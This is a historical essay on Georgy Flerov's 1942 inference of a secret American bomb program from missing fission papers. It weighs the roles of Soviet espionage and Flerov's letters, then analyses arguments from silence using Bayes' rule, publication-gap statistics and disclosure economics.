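In 1940, Georgy Flerov, then 27, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that some uranium nuclei split without being hit by anything, a process called spontaneous fission. They were measuring fission in uranium with an ionization chamber, a detector that registers the electric charge released by fragments of split nuclei. When they took away the neutron source, the chamber kept registering fission.

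The *Physical Review* printed their report in the second half of 1940, and no American response followed. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books attributes the silence to secrecy, arguing that the authorities did not want to reveal their interest in a bomb. That is possible, since Breit's committee was already reviewing American papers on fission. But physicists ignore many good papers for ordinary reasons, so one unanswered report is weak evidence of secrecy. The report matters more because it gave Flerov a personal reason to look through later issues for a reply.

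After the German invasion, Georgy Flerov joined the volunteer corps, and the army sent him to an air force academy to train as an engineer. He got permission to travel to Kazan, where the Leningrad physicists had moved, and gave a seminar arguing that they should resume their uranium work. Isai Gurevich, who attended, remembered the case as "very serious and well-grounded", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. His colleagues did not take up the proposal.

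Flerov was already arguing for a Soviet bomb project when he noticed the missing papers. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he had failed to convince his colleagues and the government, and became "even more determined" when he found no new nuclear papers in American journals. The gap gave him a reason to think that the Americans had a bomb project and that his own country could not wait.

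Shamberg writes that Flerov found nothing new on fission or chain reactions in American, British or German journals after the autumn of 1941. Stephens's reading list supports this for America but not for Germany, whose journals continued to print fission papers. Flerov was a Soviet lieutenant, and with the two countries at war he is unlikely to have had a full run of current German journals. If he did include Germany in his argument, he may have assumed that German papers he could not get had never been published.

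His reasoning about America was better. He had studied the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium metal, so he could tell which results ought to have come next. American physicists had not published a solution or shown that the problem was hopeless. If they had lost interest, somebody would probably have published a few remaining results. A complete stop in publication fitted secrecy better, and a bomb was the obvious reason for keeping fission secret in wartime.

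The silence could also have meant that the war had drawn American physicists away from fission. Soviet physicists, Flerov among them, had abandoned fission research for that reason, not to build a bomb. American physicists had moved to war work too, but Flerov could not tell from the journals how many were building a bomb and how many were working on radar.

### What he wrote, and who read it

Flerov wrote to several people, starting with those most likely to understand him. In 1942 he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who had led nuclear research in Leningrad but had left nuclear physics to protect ships from mines. Flerov sent him pages of calculations on a chain reaction with fast neutrons and a sketch of a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another to form a critical mass. He told a friend that the letter might help bring back the "prodigal son", but Kurchatov did not answer.

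Flerov then wrote to Stalin, in April 1942 according to the review of Holloway's book or in the middle of that year according to Shamberg. Both sources paraphrase his argument about the journals. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes his warning against delay, in which he said that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. In a much-quoted passage of another letter, to Sergei Kaftanov, the government's wartime representative for science, Flerov argued that the first country with a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. Neither statement gave officials a way to check whether any country was close to building a bomb.

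According to Dyakov and Gurevich, the contents of the letters are well known, but nobody has established what happened to the originals. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him. One letter did reach Kaftanov, who had some idea of what fission was because he had visited Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the brief period of Soviet-German friendship.

The government seems to have begun taking an interest by the late spring of 1942. Dyakov and Gurevich date the first official decisions to May. On 5 June a commission approved the release of Flerov and other physicists from the army, though only until the end of the year. Abram Ioffe, the director of the Leningrad institute, had to ask again before Flerov could rejoin his staff on 20 August. This timing is consistent with Flerov's letters having had an effect. But the commission released other physicists too, so officials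 may have been gathering specialists for reasons that had little to do with the letters.

### What Soviet agents had already reported

Leonid Kvasnikov, who headed the scientific and technical department of Soviet foreign intelligence, had also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium, and he concluded that the research had military importance. According to Shamberg, Kvasnikov asked Soviet intelligence officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where such research was going on.

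Shamberg does not date this request, but Kvasnikov probably sent it before the invasion of June 1941, which ended normal Soviet operations in Germany. American journals were still printing fission papers then, although fewer dealt with chain reactions. Kvasnikov may have noticed this change, or someone may have embellished the story later. If the story is true, he made better use of the silence than Flerov, who asked the government to start building a bomb. Kvasnikov asked people who could check whether anyone else was building one.

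Detailed answers arrived from London that autumn. The Soviet intelligence station there reported on a British uranium committee meeting of 16 September 1941, which had heard that a bomb could be ready in two years. The MAUD Committee's report reached Moscow in October. Shamberg names Donald Maclean as the source of the September message. Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books, judges that the source of the report was "almost certainly" John Cairncross. Maclean and Cairncross both belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of British spies recruited by Soviet intelligence.

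The British report gave Moscow details that nobody could have inferred from a gap in the journals, including the amount of uranium needed, a proposed enrichment method and an estimate of how long the work would take. The Soviet government did not act on it. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might take three years was not an urgent concern. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the information from the Cambridge spies was too good and might be a trap.

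Beria's officials prepared a memorandum for Stalin dated 10 March 1942. It described secret research in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and said the British high command considered the military use of uranium-235 solved in principle. Historians often cite this memorandum as a cause of the Soviet project. But Builo (2018), in *The Secret of the "Atomic Notebook"*, reports that Beria doubted the information and did not send the memorandum to Stalin until 6 October. By then Stalin had signed the first order on uranium, so the memorandum cannot have led to that order unless Beria had told him about its contents in person.

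Shamberg writes that Stalin himself dismissed the early reports from Britain and Germany as disinformation meant to divert Soviet resources from the war. Whether the main sceptic was Stalin or Beria, the people in power were not ready to believe the spies either, though the spies had supplied far better evidence than Flerov had.

### The German officer's notebook

In the spring of 1942 Kaftanov received another piece of evidence, this time about Germany. On the night before 23 February, Soviet troops had raided German garrisons on the northern shore of the Taganrog Gulf, near Rostov. One of them brought back a thick notebook full of formulas, graphs and diagrams. The notebook reached Colonel Ilya Starinov, a specialist in mines and sabotage. He asked university teachers in Rostov who knew German to read it, and the front commander advised him to send it to Kaftanov's office. Stepan Balezin,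 a chemist there, judged that it contained serious ideas about the military use of atomic energy.

Builo bases this account partly on a letter that Starinov wrote to Builo's father with New Year greetings for 1975. Kaftanov confirmed in memoirs published in 1985 that the notebook had existed and had influenced him, but he remembered that Ukrainian partisans had captured it. A secret police report written four days after the raid does not mention the notebook. Builo suggests that Starinov didn't tell the police about it. A later book names the dead officer as a physicist, Hans Vandervelde. Nobody has established why a nuclear physicist would have been near Taganrog or exactly what the notebook contained.

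Two participants remembered the notebook independently, so it probably reached Kaftanov. It is much less clear that the notebook revealed a German bomb project, because a physicist could have filled many pages with formulas from the open papers of 1939 and 1940. Builo calls the notebook the trigger for the Soviet bomb, but he can't show that it added anything to what Soviet physicists already knew.

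### Why Stalin agreed

Kaftanov and Ioffe proposed a nuclear weapons research centre to the State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet. Kaftanov said in his memoirs that Flerov's warning and the notebook had prompted the proposal. Some departments, including the state planning agency, objected. According to Kaftanov, Stalin paced his office and then said it had to be done.

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order. It directed the Academy of Sciences to resume its work on uranium chain reactions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Holloway describes the aim as finding out whether a uranium bomb was possible, so Stalin had approved a study rather than the construction of a bomb.

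Historians disagree about what persuaded Stalin. Shamberg thinks that Flerov's letter to Stalin "did not play a decisive role" and only added to many reports from agents. The review of Holloway's book also casts doubt on whether the letter alone would have been enough, and mentions the British report and intelligence about Germany. In his 2018 interview, Holloway does not credit the letter at all. He emphasizes information about German work, which reached Stalin by a different route from the British material, but he does not identify it. It might have been the notebook, or the reports that Soviet military intelligence received from Switzerland about research under Hahn and Werner Heisenberg. The archive summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Beria credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence on the Anglo-American project.

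Kaftanov is the main witness for Flerov's influence, and he had reasons to tell the story as he did. It gave him an important part in a famous decision. He was also writing while the Soviet government still denied that espionage had helped with the bomb, so he could hardly have credited British spies in print, even if he had known about them.

Yet historians may have been too quick to dismiss Flerov's letters on the grounds that Stalin may not have read the one addressed to him. The letter to Kaftanov is more likely to have mattered, since Kaftanov could propose a project and was willing to do so. If Builo is right about when Beria sent his memorandum, the appeal through Kaftanov succeeded before the secret police's written case arrived. Flerov probably helped bring about the order of September 1942, but there would probably have been a Soviet project without him, because the British report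 was already in Moscow and Stalin would have received Beria's memorandum within days.

### From a small laboratory to a crash program

The order did not produce much at first. Kurchatov first saw the intelligence material, including the British report, that autumn. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. On 27 November he sent Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, a list of physicists to recruit. The same day, the State Defense Committee told the metals ministry to start mining uranium, aiming for four tons of uranium salts a year.

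On 11 February 1943 the committee adopted a further decision, which Shamberg treats as the real beginning of the project. It put Molotov in charge, and Kurchatov became scientific director and head of Laboratory No. 2, a new laboratory in Moscow. Kurchatov had doubts about accepting because he did not expect to finish a bomb in time for the war and wanted to contribute to the fighting. By the end of April 1944 the laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people.

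Stalin turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash program only after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August, he set up a Special Committee under Beria, with enormous powers over people and materials. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also treats Hiroshima as the point at which the project became a high-priority industrial effort. Holloway cites official figures showing that the project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, including about 200,000 uranium miners in Eastern Europe.

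Whether Flerov's inference started the Soviet bomb therefore depends on what counts as a start. It may have contributed to the small research project of 1942, but it had no visible part in the decision of 1945, which came after newspapers had reported the destruction of Hiroshima. The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act on their advice until President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would build one. Stalin signed the necessary decrees within a month. In both cases, Soviet leaders made their largest commitments in response to public events, after ignoring or delaying action on much earlier hints.

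### How the story changed later

Builo recalls that during the Soviet period, even academic histories said that Soviet scientists had built the bomb entirely on their own and that Flerov's letter to Stalin had prompted the work. This version was convenient because it explained, without mentioning spies, how the government had known that a bomb was worth building. Flerov had used journals that anyone could read, so the authorities could praise his discovery without revealing a secret.

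Officials tightly controlled other versions of the story. Dyakov and Gurevich report that the journalist Vladimir Gubarev once recorded Khariton for almost five hours. Officials cut the resulting half-hour broadcast to ten minutes, and a month later Gubarev learned that all the recordings had been erased. Even inside the project, most scientists had not known how much came from espionage. Kurchatov read intelligence reports that he could not show to his staff, and he gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

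Holloway's 1996 article *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* says that the opening of the archives led to a "bitter dispute" over how much credit belonged to the scientists and how much to the intelligence services. He thinks the dispute reflected a larger question of whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution or their country could only catch up by borrowing and stealing from the West. The story of a young physicist who worked out the American secret for himself appeals to those who credit the scientists. Shamberg complains about exaggeration on the other side, in books that present KGB spies as the fathers of the Soviet bomb.

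Flerov's letter to Stalin and the intelligence reports were separate warnings, and the intelligence was better and came first. The British report had reached Moscow about six months before he wrote. Popular accounts still give a simpler sequence. In Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, foreign journals come into Flerov's hands "by some quirk of fate", he draws the right conclusion and writes to Stalin, and the army recalls him in 1943 because intelligence has confirmed Western work on a bomb. The order to release him actually dates from June 1942.

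Official commemoration has also made the start of the Soviet atomic project look more definite than it was. Kuzin (2019) writes in *Periodic Table of chemical elements and Soviet atomic project* that Russia dates the project from 28 September 1942 and that people in the nuclear industry celebrate the date as a professional holiday. But Dyakov and Gurevich write that real work began only in the spring of 1943.

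### How good was the inference?

Flerov was right about the United States partly because of when he looked. American physicists had started withholding papers well before October 1941, when Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to go ahead and explore a bomb. If Flerov had noticed the missing chain-reaction papers in late 1940 and concluded that America was already building a bomb, he would have been wrong, even though the papers would have been missing for much the same reason.

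He was also right to think that Britain was working on a bomb. The British government had decided to build one in the late summer of 1941. But wartime secrecy in Britain was so general that its journals were weak evidence of a bomb project.

The inference was misleading about Germany, the country that many people feared most. An observer who inferred that Germany had a secret uranium project was correct, but the project was small. Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people took part in total. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 how much money the project would need, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article written for the CIA, calls their official support "paltry", though he adds that they came close to a working reactor. In 1945 Flerov himself joined a Soviet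 mission to Germany, which found that the project had not advanced very far.

Silence in the journals could not have shown how large a fission project was. If a hundred physicists stop publishing on fission, the gap looks the same whether they have a few rooms and a little money or a whole industry behind them. An observer would need other evidence of scale, such as construction, uranium purchases or an agent's report. Soviet officers were still looking for such evidence late in the war. On 2 October 1944 Boris Merkulov, the head of state security, wrote to Beria that his service was still trying to get more detailed information on uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944).

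A Soviet physicist could guess from the gap in publications that the missing papers dealt with chain reactions, but could not guess their findings about graphite. At a conference in Moscow in November 1940, Kurchatov had said that unless new approaches appeared, a chain reaction would require very effective new ways of separating the isotopes of uranium or hydrogen. American physicists were already withholding their evidence that ordinary carbon might work instead. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, Kurchatov was the first Soviet scientist to learn that the Americans had adopted a uranium and graphite system.

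One example is spontaneous fission, which Flerov himself had discovered. Plutonium undergoes it so often that the gun-type design he had sketched would not work with plutonium, and the Americans had to develop implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to compress the plutonium. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, and they learned of the problem from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union.

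## How much should silence change a belief?

Flerov's reasoning about the missing fission papers is a version of what historians call the argument from silence, which draws a conclusion from a source's failure to mention something. Historians mostly use it to argue that an event never happened. John Lange, writing in *History and Theory* in 1966, took the usual conditions for it from handbooks of historical method. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists these conditions: a document that does not mention the event must survive, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked the event. Lange concluded that the argument can be suggestive but never conclusive, and hoped that a historian and a logician would together work out how to measure its strength.

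In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed such a measure. Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* that it rests on three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, that he would have recorded it if he had noticed it, and that the record, once made, would have survived and become known to historians. Their product is roughly the chance that historians would have a record if the event had happened. Suppose a historian starts out thinking the event is as likely to have happened as not. If each of the three probabilities is 90 per cent, the chance of a record is 73 per cent, and its absence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to 79 per cent. If each is 67 per cent, the chance of a record is 30 per cent, and its absence raises that probability only to 59 per cent.

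The argument gets weaker still when the silence is second-hand. In the 1870s Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. This argument has six steps, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each is 60 per cent likely, an undecided reader's confidence that Papias did not know these Gospels should rise only from 50 per cent to about 51. An intelligence officer who reads a digest of foreign journals instead of the journals themselves has the same problem, because the compiler may have left something out.

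Missing papers suggest that nobody is doing the research openly, but an observer looking for a secret program must also argue that somebody is doing it secretly. McGrew's questions help with the first inference. For the observer to see a paper, physicists who were free to publish would have to do the work, a journal would have to print it, and the journal would have to reach the observer. If each of these is 93 per cent likely, the observer has about an 80 per cent chance of seeing a paper, and a 20 per cent chance of seeing none even when there is no secret program. The weak point in Flerov's reasoning about Germany was probably whether the journals would reach him.

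Duncan's example from Sherlock Holmes is a closer parallel for the second part. A horse disappears from a stable at night, the dog does not bark, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that the dog might have been asleep, drugged or eating, and that the witnesses might have missed a bark. He thinks the inference was useful because it led Holmes to firmer evidence. Kvasnikov reportedly used the missing uranium papers in the same way.

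### Bayes' rule and two illustrations

Bayes' rule tells an observer how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is therefore odds of 0.25, or one to four. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give the rule in this form:

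posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observer noticed the silence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the silence is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(silence, if there is a secret program) ÷ P(silence, if there is none)

A ratio above 1 makes a program more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. If the ratio is exactly 1, the silence is not evidence either way. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's imagined china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not the teapot existed, so seeing nothing should not change their belief about whether it exists.

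The table applies the rule to two cases, using invented probabilities for illustration. In the first, a Soviet physicist in 1942 puts the chance of an American bomb program at 20 per cent before checking the journals. In the second, an observer starts with the same estimate for a secret project at a laboratory that publishes little anyway.

| | Fission, 1942 | Laboratory that publishes little |
|---|---|---|
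| Prior probability of a secret program | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of silence with a program | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of silence without one | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 1.09 |
| Probability after silence | 54% | 21% |
| Probability after continued publication | 1.5% | 5% |

In the fission case, the prior odds of a secret program are 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1.19, which is a probability of 1.19 ÷ 2.19, or 54 per cent. Out of a hundred such situations, 20 would involve a secret program, and 19 of those would be silent. Of the other 80, 16 would be silent for innocent reasons. A secret program would therefore be present in 19 of the 35 silent cases, or 54 per cent.

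If American physicists had kept publishing on chain reactions, that would have been stronger evidence against a program than their silence was for one. Continued publication has a 5 per cent chance with a program and an 80 per cent chance without one, so the ratio is 0.0625 and the probability of a program drops from 20 per cent to 1.5 per cent. An observer who would have found continued publication reassuring has to find silence worrying, at least a little. People who repeat the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence overlook this. According to Duncan, Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that the slogan fails when somebody has searched for the evidence.

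The laboratory that publishes little is almost certain to be silent whether or not it has a secret program, so its silence changes an observer's estimate by only about one percentage point. The absence of British fission papers under wartime blanket secrecy is similarly weak evidence.

The chance of silence without a program matters most. In the fission example, if that chance is 20 per cent, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 5, however strict the secrecy. If the observer thinks the war would probably have stopped publication anyway, and raises the chance to 60 per cent, the posterior probability falls from 54 per cent to 28. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the posterior rises to 83. People who worry about secret programs would learn more from listing the other possible causes of silence than from thinking hard about how a program would cause it, as they tend to do.

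All these numbers are guesses, and Duncan objects that Bayes' rule cannot supply numbers that nobody has. He thinks that in practice an argument from silence rests on the authority of an expert who knows the evidence. Lange also doubted that anyone could measure the probabilities for a unique historical event. Milstead's answer is to try the highest and lowest figures a reasonable person would accept. In the fission example, that gives a posterior between 28 and 83 per cent, a wide range but entirely above the prior of 20 per cent. Such a result might justify sending somebody to investigate, but on its own it would hardly justify a national bomb project.

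The rule also explains why Flerov could not learn the size of a program from the journals. If a large program and a small one are both 95 per cent likely to cause silence, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The silence makes both more probable but does not change their relative probability.

The ratios for several silences can be multiplied only if each silence adds new evidence. Suppose a second journal also stops printing fission papers. Using 4.75 twice would raise the probability from 54 to 85 per cent. But if the same referees control both journals, or one war has emptied both, the second journal would have gone quiet anyway once the first did. Its silence then has a ratio of about 1, and the probability stays at 54 per cent.

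### How long must a gap be?

A gap in publication can also occur by chance. If papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. In a field with twelve papers a year, the chance of six empty months is e^(−6), or 0.25 per cent. In a field with one paper a year, it is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, so half a year of silence is more likely than not. The chance of a gap falls to about 5 per cent when it lasts three times the average interval between papers, which is three months in the busy field and three years in the quiet one.

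The *Physical Review*'s silence easily passes this test. Stephens's reading list has 24 of the journal's fission papers for 1941 and none for 1942. If the rate had not changed, the chance of a year with none would have been about one in 26 billion. Even if war work had cut the expected number to eight, as the general decline of physics publishing suggests, the chance would have been about one in 3,000. A reader at the end of 1941 had much weaker evidence. The number had dropped from 16 in the first half of the year to 8 in the second, but random timing would put eight or fewer of 24 papers in the second half about 8 per cent of the time.

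A very small chance of bad luck does not make a secret program very likely, because luck is only one of the innocent explanations. Let *s* be the chance that something innocent, such as war service or a lost grant, has stopped publication altogether. Then:

P(silence, if there is no program) = s + (1 − s) × e^(−rt)

If *s* is 20 per cent and there is no secret program, the field with twelve papers a year has a 20.2 per cent probability of six empty months, nearly all of it from *s*. Waiting another year would make a gap by chance negligible, but the probability would still be about 20 per cent. In the field with one paper a year, the probability of six empty months is 69 per cent without a program and 98 per cent with one that has a 95 per cent chance of stopping publication. The ratio is then only 1.43, which raises a prior of 20 per cent to 26 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the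 field with twelve papers a year.

The formula assumes that papers arrive one by one, but research groups often finish a project and publish several papers together. If the twelve papers a year come from four projects with three papers each, the rate should be four a year. The chance of six months without a paper is then 14 per cent, more than fifty times the earlier figure. The rate may also be falling for ordinary reasons, as it was for fission after the rush of early 1939.

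Publication delay makes a gap slower to detect and harder to date. A journal that takes three months to print a paper will keep printing old papers for three months after researchers stop submitting. In the field with twelve papers a year, the observer then needs about three more months before the gap looks unusual, so the earliest sensible alarm comes half a year after the decision to stop. The observer also has to subtract the printing delay to estimate when the decision was made, and will otherwise connect the decision with the wrong events.

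At the end of the record, the most recent issues may not have arrived or been indexed yet. Suppose an observer counts six empty months, but the issues for the last three are still on a ship. The evidence then covers only three empty months, and the chance of a gap that long is 5 per cent, not 0.25 per cent. Either secrecy or an incomplete library could explain a sudden stop at the end of a record.

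### Choosing where to look

The figure of 0.25 per cent applies to a six-month period that the observer picked in advance. Usually an observer notices a gap first and then measures it from the last paper before it to the first one after it, which selects for unusually empty periods. In ten years, a field with twelve papers a year has about 120 intervals between papers. Around six of them will be longer than three months, and there is about a one in four chance that at least one will be longer than six months.

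Searching many fields produces more false alarms. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 fields, each averaging twelve papers a year, for six months without a paper. Suppose also that one field hides a secret program and that chance is the only other cause of gaps. The analyst should expect two or three gaps by chance and, very probably, one caused by the program. Any given gap then has only about a 28 per cent chance of indicating a program, even though its likelihood ratio is 383. Allowing for gaps caused by lost grants and changes of fashion would make that chance far lower.

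The best protection against being misled by a chance gap is to have a reason for choosing the field before counting papers. Flerov had one, since he was looking for replies to his own discovery in a subject he knew well. An analyst who has found a gap by searching can treat it as a suggestion and watch for another six months. Papers will almost certainly reappear if the gap was luck, but the silence will continue if it has a lasting cause, which the analyst must still identify.

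### Why silence usually looks like bad news

Somebody has usually chosen the silence, often knowing that others will draw conclusions from it, and these calculations leave that choice out. Economists have studied this kind of choice since around 1980, mostly for companies deciding what to tell customers or investors.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller who cannot get away with lying but need not tell the whole truth. A box can hold up to a hundred apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty.

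Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose, for example, a company has a research result worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 million dollars, each equally likely, and wants investors to value the result as highly as possible.

1. If every company stays silent, investors pay the average, 30. Companies with results worth 40 or 50 do better by publishing.
2. Investors now know that a silent company has 10, 20 or 30, and pay the average of those, 20. The company with 30 publishes.
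3. Silence now means 10 or 20, and is worth 15. The company with 20 publishes.
4. Only the company with 10 is left, and investors know what its silence means.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman does best to reveal everything relevant. Milgrom notes that this relies on the extreme assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

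If unravelling worked perfectly, no company that cared about its reputation would hide a good result. Silence would be a sign of failure, and a publication gap would suggest that a group had run out of ideas. But companies do keep secrets, and later theorists explained why by dropping one or another of the argument's assumptions.

### Costs and doubt

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure costs something, for example because rivals can use the information. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simplified version. The company discloses a result only if its value is at least a threshold *T*, at which disclosing and staying silent pay equally well:

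T − c = average value of all results below T

Here *c* is the cost of disclosure. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below the threshold *T* is *T*/2, so *T* is 2*c*. With a cost of 10, companies with results below 20 stay silent, and investors value a silent company at 10. With a cost of 30, the threshold is 60, and many silent companies have quite good results. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses anything. Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls when the information is more precise. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains that withholding precise information harms a company more.

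The cost can also fall with time, which lowers the threshold. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* suggests that this may explain why some companies report late. If the cost in the example falls from 30 to 10, the company releases results worth between 20 and 60 that it had been withholding. The *Physical Review* printed many of its withheld fission papers in 1946, when wartime secrecy had become less important, which fits the same pattern.

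Ronald Dye explained silence without assuming that disclosure is costly. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), he asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their share price but not their future earnings. According to Smith, Dye's explanation is that investors can't be sure a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

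Suppose 100 companies have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 25 of their managers don't know what their company is worth. Those 25 have nothing to disclose, so they stay silent, and their companies are worth 50 on average. The other 75 managers know their company's value, and the 25 with values below 33 also stay silent. Their companies are worth about 17 on average. Investors can't tell the two kinds of silent company apart, so they value each at the average for all 50, about 33. A manager who knows their company is worth 30 is therefore better off saying nothing.

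This protects the silent manager only because investors think reasonably well of companies that have nothing to report. A research group with nothing to report may have failed. If the 25 uninformed companies in the example were worth nothing, they would lower the average, and every manager with a result of any value would want to publish it. Dye's explanation therefore fits better when a group's results might arrive at any time than when its sponsors expect a result by now. Smith gives clinical trials as a case that suits the explanation. Where managers clearly have the information, he thinks disclosure costs are the more likely reason for silence.

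Ordinary people seem to take such motives into account. Young and colleagues asked 325 people in Britain to imagine a politician who ignores a question about whether the government's tax reforms have made the nation richer. Most became less confident that the reforms had worked. The effect was larger when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, than when it was a junior member of parliament, who might not. It was also larger when the question was asked in parliament, where the participants had learned that lying was illegal, than in the street. When the question was whether the reforms had increased the nation's debt, silence made people more inclined to believe that they had. A model based on these motives predicted the average answers in the eight versions of the story very closely.

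In both versions, people concluded that the politician wanted to give a convenient answer but could not do so honestly. The head of a secret weapons program would likewise want foreigners to believe that the program does not exist, so a refusal to deny the program suggests that it exists. But the politician was answering a direct question. Nobody had asked the American physicists anything when they stopped publishing, so their silence was weaker evidence of a secret program.

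### When the best results stay secret

In Verrecchia's and Dye's models, as Smith presents them, companies with poorer results stay silent. This is the usual reading of silence, but in Verrecchia's case it depends on disclosure costing the same for every result. For dangerous or commercially useful research, the cost probably rises with the value of the result, because a better result is more useful to an enemy or a rival. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) develop a model along these lines in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, in which disclosure costs more when the manager has a greater information advantage.

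The next table uses the five results from the unravelling example and adds invented figures for the harm done by publishing them.

| Value of the result | Harm from publishing | Net gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 50 | 60 | −10 |

In the first case, a physicist gets credit for publishing and nothing for staying silent. She publishes the first four results and withholds only the best one. An observer who knows she has a result can therefore infer from her silence that it is the most valuable kind, which is the opposite of what unravelling predicts. If there is instead an even chance that she has found nothing, her silence raises the probability that she has the best result only from 10 per cent to 17 per cent.

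A company behaves differently if its share price depends on what investors infer. It withholds the best result because of the harm disclosure would cause. But once investors know that some silent companies have excellent results, companies with poor results can stay silent too and be valued more highly than they should be. In this example, companies with results worth 10, 20 and 50 stay silent, and investors value each of them at about 27, while companies with middling results of 30 and 40 disclose them. According to Smith, Alfred Wagenhofer found equilibria of this kind in 1990, in which a company discloses only moderate values because good news might provoke someone else to harm it.

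The company's silence then lowers the expected value from 30 to 27, which is mildly bad news for an investor. But it also raises the chance of the best result from one in five to one in three. An investor who cares about the average and an intelligence officer who cares about a single dangerous possibility can therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the same silence.

Breit's committee withheld only the sensitive papers, so it behaved more like the physicist in the example than like the company. Such selective silence is more informative than a general decline in publication, because few innocent causes would remove a field's most useful results and leave the rest. A lost grant or a staff shortage would normally affect dull and important papers alike.

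Whether disclosing good news hurts a company also depends on how rivals would respond. Smith distinguishes news that would discourage competitors, such as a company's progress with its own technology, from news that would encourage them, such as strong demand for a product they could also sell. Disclosing the first kind impresses investors and deters rivals, while disclosing the second attracts competition. A single discovery can contain both kinds. Announcing that a method works may make some rivals give up, but explaining the method helps them catch up, so a company may have good reason to publish the result and keep the method secret.

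Secrecy is also less useful if the rival is going to act anyway. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, in which a company decides whether to reveal information that might attract a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter the market whatever the company reveals, the company discloses everything to please investors. If the competitor is hesitating, the company may stay silent. Joliot's team and Szilard disagreed over much the same point in 1939.

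## How have intelligence services used publication gaps?

During the war, the physicist Rudolf Peierls and his assistant Klaus Fuchs used public sources in Britain to assess the German uranium project. They read German journals and checked the course lists that German universities published to see whether physicists had left their posts. Most were apparently still teaching their usual subjects, which Peierls took as a sign that Germany had no crash program to build a bomb.

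He could learn something about a program's scale from the lecture lists that he could not have learned from missing papers. A program as large as the American one would have taken so many physicists away from teaching that the universities could hardly have hidden it. Germany's project was small enough for professors to work on it and keep lecturing, so the lists could only rule out a large one. The lists would also have been harder to interpret in a country that had put most of its physicists on war work, as the United States had by 1942.

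### Soviet secrecy after the war

Missing papers became much less useful as evidence when Western intelligence services turned to the Soviet Union. In June 1947 the Soviet government extended its list of state secrets to unfinished discoveries and inventions in every field of science, including fields with no military use. Officials checked all scientific material before publication. A Soviet physicist with no recent papers might have been designing a warhead or doing harmless work that a censor refused to release, so the likelihood ratio of a silence was close to 1.

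American intelligence detected the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, by sampling the air. Within days, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive debris from the explosion. Censorship can't stop debris from crossing a border, but air sampling reveals a weapon only after someone has exploded one. The United States had no information on the Soviet thermonuclear program before August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. Until then the program was a false negative, because it left no publication gap that stood out from the general silence.

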